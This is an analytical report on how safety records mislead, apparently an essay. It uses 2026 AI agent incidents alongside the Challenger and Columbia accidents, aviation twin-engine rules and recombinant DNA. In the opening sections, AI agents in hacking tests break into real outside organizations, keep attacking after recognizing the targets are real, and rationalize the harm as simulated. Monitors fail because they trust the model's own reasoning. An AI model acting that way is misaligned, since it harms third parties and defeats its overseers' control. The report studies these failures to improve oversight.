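Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote that compared with incidents six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was not sure that another warning would come before it was too late. This is an informed impression, and the agents were seeking test scores rather than power. But iterative deployment depends on getting such warnings in time, because a developer can learn from incidents only if the early ones are mild enough to recover from. The Hugging Face breach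 was mild enough, but nobody has shown that the next such incident will be.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the transcripts of its own hacking tests. It began on 23 July, stopped all such tests the same day, and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it open. The models broke into the systems of three organizations, with the first break-in in April. By the time it published, Anthropic had reached two of the organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

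Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts, which it found in August while gathering material for an independent review by METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to quit, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. Unable to quit, it attacked an outside machine, which it mistook for part of the exercise, and gained administrator access. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, sent 9.2 million of them for closer review, and found no other case as severe.

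For months, Anthropic appeared to have a clean record in these tests. Applying the rule of three to 141,006 runs with no known incident would have given an upper bound on the risk of about one in 47,000 runs. In fact, at least six runs had ended in a break-in, four with Opus 4.7 and one with each of two other models. That is one in 23,500, twice the supposed upper bound. The four Opus 4.7 runs were not independent, since they repeated one exercise and attacked the same company, but even counting them as one incident puts the rate at the bound.

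The formula was not at fault, because it counts only clean trials, and a run is a clean trial only if somebody has checked it. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that its monitoring had missed tests like these, especially those in environments built by other companies. It had checked some high-risk tests as they ran, but mostly it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The runs it did not check should not have counted as evidence either way.

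The search of 481 million transcripts is much better evidence, but its value also depends on how well the search method detects incidents. It is reassuring that the search found all four known incidents again, but a method that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these incidents looked like when it designed the search. Anthropic could test the method more directly by planting realistic fake incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

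Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on the absence of warning signs in earlier models. The company did not know about the January incident, in which an early version of the model it was assessing had attacked a real organization. The incident would have weakened the claim that Anthropic's checks reliably revealed serious misbehaviour. It would not have refuted the report's conclusion about hidden aims, because the model was trying to finish its exercise. In September the company wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

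An earlier discovery might have prevented the other incidents. All four took place in tests built by the same partner, Irregular, and all involved internet access that should have been blocked. When Anthropic found the problem in July, it stopped its hacking tests within a day. If it had done the same in January, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 would probably not have reached the internet from these exercises.

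### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. The models had been told to break into a target and believed, perhaps reasonably, that their environment was simulated. On this view, the fault was in the company's equipment, and its record on misalignment was still largely intact.

By September Anthropic had changed its mind, chiefly because of experiments with Mythos 5. This model had published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model individual pieces of evidence from the incident, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in only about 1% of its actions. Stronger hints that the systems were real made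 the model more likely to say so but not significantly more likely to stop. When Anthropic stated outright that a target was on the public internet, the model always abandoned that way of publishing the software.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning about the evidence, and a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. The same events counted as faulty equipment in July and as misalignment in September. A developer that stopped investigating after the first explanation could have kept citing a clean record on misalignment. Anthropic raised its overall risk rating in August, when it had only part of this analysis.

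The equipment explanation also doesn't cover every case. In early August the UK's AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test in which AISI had deliberately given the model internet access.

Anthropic's reading of the trend across models also changed. In July it noted that only the most recent of the three models, an internal research model, had stopped on its own when it identified its target as real. Anthropic called this consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but wanted more testing before drawing a conclusion. When Anthropic later reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the original stop may have been luck.

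### Older models and weaker safeguards

The four incidents do not show that weaker models are safe and stronger ones dangerous. Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos 5, but Anthropic rated the impact of its incident the most serious of the three disclosed in July, because the model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real but continued because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic simulated similar situations, Mythos 5 behaved worst, but the more capable Mythos 5.1 did better.

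The three models in the July report used only basic techniques, so these runs differed from thousands of harmless ones mostly in the opportunity they gave the models. Critics who expected trouble only from much stronger models have to explain why older ones caused it. Defenders, however, can no longer say that these older models caused no harm in testing, and the older models already showed the behaviour that worries Anthropic in its newer ones.

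Like OpenAI, Anthropic had run the models without the safeguards against hacking used in its products. It found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three main incidents, and that new monitors that can stop a model mid-task reliably catch such behaviour. But another new monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Wijk had seen the same weakness in the AI analysis of OpenAI's agents. Two safeguards that both rely on the model's explanation can fail together, so a developer should not treat them as independent.

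Anthropic responded by tightening its precautions. It wrote that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the setup of the test environment. It paused external hacking tests of unreleased models until partners agreed to check before each test that the sandbox was sealed and the task could be solved, and to stop any run that went outside its limits.

METR's review of the incidents has broader terms than its investigation at OpenAI. Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information. The first agreement, signed in September, was for eight weeks and can be extended. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* points out that METR's November report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research was separate from the review.

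### Incidents missing from the record

The developers found these incidents at very different speeds, and none through routine monitoring of attacks on outsiders.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | January | August | Gathering transcripts for METR |
| Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model | From April | 24 July | A review after OpenAI's disclosure |
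| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | 20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems |

Victims were not a reliable source of information either. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. But the first two organizations Anthropic contacted had noticed nothing. If OpenAI's agents had avoided the company's own systems and Hugging Face had been less watchful, Anthropic might not have started looking when it did.

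Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, said in Gallagher, Manson and Robertson's *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Anthropic found the attacks because it started looking, and that nobody knows how widespread hacking by autonomous AI is. This limits what anyone can infer from other developers' silence. Finding no attacks is some evidence of safety if a company has searched its transcripts but almost none if it hasn't, and the public record may look the same in both cases.

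Even a developer that knows about an incident may not disclose it. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other websites. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this until Reuters made it public, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, told The Indian Express that he believed the Hugging Face breach was unprecedented but couldn't be sure while reporting remained voluntary.

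Outsiders had already documented many smaller cases. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published before the July disclosures, describes dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, as The Decoder reported. Anyone who called the record clean in June either didn't know about these cases or didn't think them serious enough to count.

Slow detection matters more when developers build models quickly. According to METR's November report, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. At that pace, a company that takes seven months to discover an incident could train several more models before it learns that an earlier model's record was wrong. It might also base the initial safeguards for some of those models on that record.

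*Update on Security at METR* (2026) reported that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders during METR's own evaluations. It also described two attacks on METR by outsiders. One failed to reach internal data, and the other resulted in the theft of a key for using public AI models. METR believed that neither attack had exposed sensitive information, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

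## How other fields have treated incident-free records

METR took its near misses as warnings, but AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for workplace safety professionals, says the research is unequivocal that people find near misses reassuring much more often than alarming.

### Experiments on near misses

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a fictional space mission. The mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and escaped failure only by luck in a third. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed.

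In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley tested whether near misses also change what people do. Participants operated a simulated Mars rover and chose between a safer and a riskier course. Everyone received the same data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier course more often.

Dillon and Tinsley found that the near misses made people feel safer without a matching change in their estimate of the probability of failure. They concluded that the results did not fit well with the explanation that the group had reasonably taken survival as some evidence that the hazard was small.

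*Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) examines how people prepare for storms and floods after escaping earlier ones. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011), both the general public and professional risk experts took less care after a near miss, so expertise doesn't seem to prevent the effect.

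Some near misses do alarm people. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios about a house in a hurricane's path, a cruise in hurricane season and an oil rig in a storm. People took more risk after a near miss they saw as a disaster that did not happen, which the researchers call *resilient*, and more precautions after one they saw as a disaster that almost happened, which they call *vulnerable*. In an article on PreventionWeb, they point out that the same event, such as a hurricane that weakens just before it reaches a city, can often be seen either way. Dillon-Merrill (2020) concludes that facts about costs and probabilities may not be enough to make people act, and that the story told with them matters too.

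These were mostly hypothetical choices, and people with their own homes or jobs at stake may behave differently. But a small calculation shows how much a risk estimate can depend on how an event is described. Suppose a flood barrier is equally likely to be strong or weak. Water gets past a strong barrier in 1% of storms and a weak one in 20%. When water gets past either kind, a disaster follows one time in ten. In the next storm, water gets past the barrier but no disaster follows. An official who records only "no disaster" should lower the probability that the barrier is weak from 50% to 49.5%, but one who also records that water got past the barrier should raise it to 95%.

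### The shuttle's damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

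On the space shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas reached a rubber seal in a booster joint and eroded it by 0.053 inches. Nobody raised this at the top-level review before the next flight. All 24 flights before the Challenger accident returned safely, but the Rogers Commission's list shows signs of heat or damage on the joint seals of two of the first nine and 12 of the next 15.

A safety check probably caused part of the increase. Engineers tested each joint for leaks by blowing air into it, and the air made holes in the putty that protected the rings. Hot gas then came through the holes in narrow jets. As engineers raised the test pressure on the booster's nozzle joint from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. They kept the higher pressure because the putty could hide a faulty seal at lower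 pressures.

NASA also set 0.090 inches as the acceptable limit for ring erosion. Thiokol had calculated that a jet of gas could remove no more than that, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had held in a laboratory test, which left a margin of about 5%. On a flight in April 1985, gas eroded a ring in a nozzle joint to a depth of 0.171 inches, almost twice the limit. That ring had never sealed. The backup ring held, but it had also lost some rubber.

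NASA's manager for the boosters, Lawrence Mulloy, responded with a *launch constraint*, requiring staff to deal with the problem before each flight, but he then waived it every time. Six flights returned under a waiver, five of them with more signs of heat or damage on their seals, before Challenger was lost on the seventh.

Mulloy's explanation for the April damage was that engineers had checked that joint at the middle pressure and could have missed a bad seal. They now used the highest pressure. Sally Ride, an astronaut who served on the Commission, suggested that if the calculation had failed for the nozzle joint, NASA should also have doubted the similar calculation for the joints between segments, one of which failed on Challenger.

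The night before the Challenger launch was very cold, and engineers worried that cold rubber would seal the joints between the booster segments too slowly. Managers looked at the temperatures of the flights on which these joints had been damaged, but left out the flights without damage. They saw no pattern, because damage had occurred at temperatures from 53 to 75 degrees Fahrenheit.

| Temperature of the joints at launch | Flights | Flights with damage between segments |
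|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been about one in 300. Challenger launched with its joints at 31°F. The undamaged flights were useful as a comparison group that could show when damage occurs, but NASA had mainly used the safe landings as reassurance.

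### Feynman on earlier success

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's reviewers often accepted a risk because an earlier flight had survived it. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at one in 100,000.

Twenty-four safe flights could hardly settle the disagreement. If the engineers' figure was right, NASA had a 79% chance of getting through them all, and if the managers' figure was right, it was almost certain to. The safe record was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' figure as under the engineers'. Feynman preferred evidence from other solid-fuel rockets, which had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights, or about one in 25. He thought great care might get the rate a little below one in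 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

Feynman also objected to how officials described the damage. Before Challenger's last flight, they noted that gas had earlier burned a third of the way through an O-ring's radius, while in a test a ring had failed only when cut through the whole radius. They called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge still stands, but its designers intended no cracks, so it has no safety factor.

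The shuttle's main engines worked perfectly on that flight, but Feynman found the same drift in the rules for them. Under the original rule, NASA could approve an engine for a given running time only if two samples had run twice as long without failing. When cracks appeared in the turbine blades of a fuel pump, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which inspectors had found the earliest crack. About two thirds of the blade sets that ran longer than that had cracks. Officials then proposed to count only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

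NASA counted a cracked turbine blade in the space shuttle's main engines as a failure only if the blade fractured. Richard Feynman accepted that this might be safe if cracks always grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, and three engines had run for a long time with cracked blades. He objected that nobody knew whether cracks always grow that slowly. AI developers face the same temptation to leave out less serious problems when they decide which harms to count.

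### Normalization of deviance

Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, describe how success can lead an organization towards failure. Engineers and managers have partly conflicting goals and learn from experience. Each success makes them more confident of the next, so they gradually cut margins and costs. Starbuck and Milliken call this *fine-tuning*, and argue that it makes success less likely and continues until there is a serious failure.

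Suppose a team starts with a 0.1% risk of disaster per flight, and after each safe flight it cuts costs in a way that raises the risk by half. The team has a 54% chance of completing 14 flights without a disaster. The 15th flight then carries a 29% risk, even though the team has its best record yet. The rule of three doesn't apply here because the risk keeps changing.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave this drift its usual name, normalization of deviance, in her 1996 book on the Challenger launch. She told Discover's *Looking Back at the Challenger Disaster* that the accident surprised managers as much as anyone, and that they had not argued for a launch they knew was risky. She rejected the popular story that they had gambled with the crew's lives.

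*System Effects* explains why the warnings looked harmless at the time. Some were mixed, because a flight with seal damage would be followed by one with less or none, and engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because the circumstances were so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Eventually the damage became routine, and people took that as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. NASA did stop flights for plainly dangerous problems, such as a cracked fuel duct, but the seals never looked like that kind of problem.

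Higher-level reviewers did not correct the mistake because they depended on the project engineers for information. Vaughan calls this *structural secrecy*. The engineers believed the seals were acceptable and passed that belief up with the data, so nobody had to hide anything. OpenAI's leaders also did not know about the agents' message board before the Hugging Face breach.

NASA made many changes after the Challenger accident, but its safety offices still got their money from the programmes they oversaw. In 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the shuttle Columbia during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return. Foam had broken off on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to accept this much as it had accepted the burned seals. Its shuttle manager said "We were comfortable with it" as he showed reporters a piece of foam a few days after Columbia broke up.

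These histories show convincingly how a good record can mislead careful people, but they can't show how often it does. Researchers study Challenger and Columbia because they ended in disaster, and few people would write a book about a company that tolerated a small defect for 30 years without harm. According to Vaughan, the shuttle had anomalies on every mission, so grounding it for each one would have meant never flying.

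In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents in his essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He was mainly concerned with *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and an agent that reads it obeys them. Rehberger argued that companies know a model's output is unreliable and can be manipulated, but increasingly let agents act on it without a person checking it. Each time nothing bad happens, they trust it a little more. In his view, they mistake a lack of successful attacks for good security.

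Rehberger argued by analogy and did not measure how much companies had relaxed their caution or how many attacks resulted. But the later incidents fit his description fairly well, and Anthropic's suspicion that its staff had become careless about approving commands does too.

### Twin-engine airliners over the ocean

Airline regulators have also relaxed a rule partly because of a good record, with much better results. From 1953, US rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flying time, at one-engine speed, of a suitable airport. The rule dated from the age of piston engines, which failed often. Jet engines proved far more reliable, but twin-engine jets still had to take indirect routes across the Atlantic.

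The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) raised the limit to 120 minutes in 1985 and to 180 minutes in 1988, for airlines and aircraft that met its conditions. The main condition was that crews had to shut down engines in flight no more than about 0.05 times per 1,000 engine hours for the 120-minute limit, and about 0.02 times for the 180-minute limit. A type of engine normally needed at least 250,000 hours of use worldwide before the FAA would assess it. An airline usually needed a year's experience with the aircraft and engine before it could fly 120-minute routes, and another year flying those before it could fly 180-minute routes.

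A single engine shutdown is a near miss, because the aircraft can land safely on the other engine. The FAA counted these shutdowns and used them to estimate the risk of a crash. The table assumes a seven-hour flight, engines that fail independently, and a crew that always needs the full time allowed to reach an airport.

| Time allowed to reach an airport | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Chance of losing both engines on a flight |
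|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 14 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 60 million |

The second aircraft may fly 50% further from the nearest suitable airport, but its risk is only about a quarter as large, because both engines have to fail and each is two and a half times as reliable. An airline therefore got the longer limit only if its engines were reliable enough to more than offset the added risk.

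Regulators could never have shown this by counting crashes. By the rule of three, they would need about 180 million flights without a crash to show a risk below one in 60 million. Engine shutdowns are also rare, but common enough to tell a good engine from a bad one. In 250,000 hours, an engine that only just meets the 120-minute standard would have about 12 shutdowns, and one that only just meets the 180-minute standard would have about five.

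The calculation fails if both engines stop for the same reason. The FAA anticipated some shared causes and, for instance, discouraged airlines from having the same mechanic do the same job on both engines before a flight. In August 2001, an Air Transat Airbus A330 leaked fuel over the Atlantic after a faulty repair to one engine. The crew unknowingly fed fuel from the good side into the leak, and both engines stopped. The pilots glided to an airport in the Azores, and all 306 people on board survived. Independent failures of two engines do not appear to have caused the loss of any airliner on these long routes, and regulators have since allowed some aircraft types to fly more than five hours from an airport.

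Regulators have sometimes accepted test results in place of a record from airline service. In 1995 the FAA approved the Boeing 777 to fly up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport before it had carried any paying passengers. Boeing and its engine maker had run an engine through 3,000 simulated flights on the ground and flown an aircraft through about 1,000 test flights. They could do this because engineers knew from earlier aircraft what makes engines stop, and designed the tests to provoke those failures.

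### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut genes out of one organism and join them to the DNA of another, which they called *recombinant DNA*. They usually put the result into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and spread. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off the most worrying experiments, and in June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued strict guidelines that banned some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of laboratory containment. Few laboratories had facilities for the highest level.

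NIH began to loosen its recombinant DNA guidelines within three years of issuing them. By then many laboratories had worked with recombinant DNA and nobody had reported an illness, but this was weak evidence of safety, because the work had been done under strict containment and a cancer might take decades to appear. Researchers had also tested the hazard directly by having volunteers swallow *E. coli* K-12, the weakened strain that most laboratories used. It died out in their guts within days.

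A team led by Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe then tried to bring about the feared event. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can give them tumours, into K-12. Mice that were fed or injected with the bacteria did not become infected. In related tests with a virus that infects bacteria, some material carrying two joined copies of the polyoma DNA did infect mice when injected, though far less readily than polyoma itself. Critics argued that this revealed a route to infection that nobody had demonstrated before. Most researchers in the field concluded that a virus's genes were much less dangerous in K-12 than in the virus itself, which mice could catch anyway.

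NIH relaxed the rules in a revision that took effect in January 1979, and a year later it allowed most work with K-12 at the lowest level of containment. It kept stricter rules for dangerous microbes. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists had since done countless experiments with recombinant DNA without a reported incident.

A safety record with one organism was not enough to show that work with others was safe. In 2001 Australian researchers reported adding a single mouse gene to mousepox virus, hoping to make mice infertile. The altered virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox and many that had been vaccinated. It did not escape, and mousepox does not infect people, but no one could have predicted the result from 25 years of safe work with a weak gut bacterium.

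### Comparing the cases with AI releases

The comparison in the table is an inference from these histories, not a published finding.

| | Shuttle seals | Twin-engine airliners | Recombinant DNA | AI releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did people measure the hazard directly? | Partly, and they discounted bad results | Yes, through engine shutdowns | Yes, for K-12 | Often for abilities, less reliably for behaviour |
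| Did they count near misses? | They recorded them but treated them as acceptable | Yes, and approval depended on them | Few occurred, so they relied on experiments | Unevenly, and some came to light months later |
| How large was each step? | Small, but with no fixed limit | Fixed in advance | Fixed by type of organism and experiment | Known only after testing |
| Who decided? | The organization that wanted to launch | An outside regulator | The agency that funded much of the research | Mostly the developer |
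| Could they reverse the step? | Yes, between flights | Yes | Yes for the rules, no for an escaped organism | Yes for hosted models, no for published ones |

AI developers come closest to the two good cases when they relax a restriction on a model they already run. OpenAI did this when it tried allowing longer texts for a few GPT-3 customers. The model stayed the same, just as the aircraft stayed the same when the FAA let it fly further from an airport, and OpenAI could have restored the limit the same day.

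The resemblance is much weaker when a developer cites one model's record to justify fewer safeguards on the next. The FAA approved particular combinations of aircraft and engine, and a new combination had to build its own record or pass demanding tests. NIH eased the rules for E. coli K-12 without assuming that a virus would be as harmless. A developer that followed either example would judge a new model on its own evidence. The difference between two models can also be harder to judge in advance than the difference between 120 and 180 minutes of diversion time.

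Developers could copy the FAA's use of near misses fairly easily. They could publish how many times per 1,000 runs a model tries to leave its sandbox, including attempts that a barrier stops, and set a rate above which they must reduce access. Agents do so many runs that a developer could collect the data in days, whereas a new engine might take years to reach 250,000 hours.

It would be harder to turn that rate of escape attempts into a risk of disaster. Engineers know what else has to happen for an aircraft to crash after one engine stops, and the first failure isn't a deliberate step towards the next. The harm from an escape attempt depends on the model's skill and what it finds outside, so the same number of attempts can be far more dangerous with a stronger model. Agents can also help one another, as they did in the Hugging Face breach, so one success may lead to many. A developer could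 use the rate to compare versions of similar ability, but a low rate wouldn't be enough evidence to give a much stronger model more freedom.

AI developers also differ from airlines in who makes the final decision. An airline that wanted longer routes had to convince the FAA, which had no commercial interest in them. NASA's managers had a schedule to keep and could waive their own constraint. NIH was less independent than the FAA but more so than NASA's managers, and critics complained at the time that it both promoted and regulated the research. Outside evaluators such as METR and AISI can test a frontier model and publish their findings, but the developer usually decides whether to release it.

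An outside regulator would not be enough without a good measure of the hazard. NASA had an external safety panel, but Vaughan found that it visited rarely and heard about a problem only if engineers had already called it serious. The FAA, by contrast, required airlines to report a number whether or not they thought it mattered.
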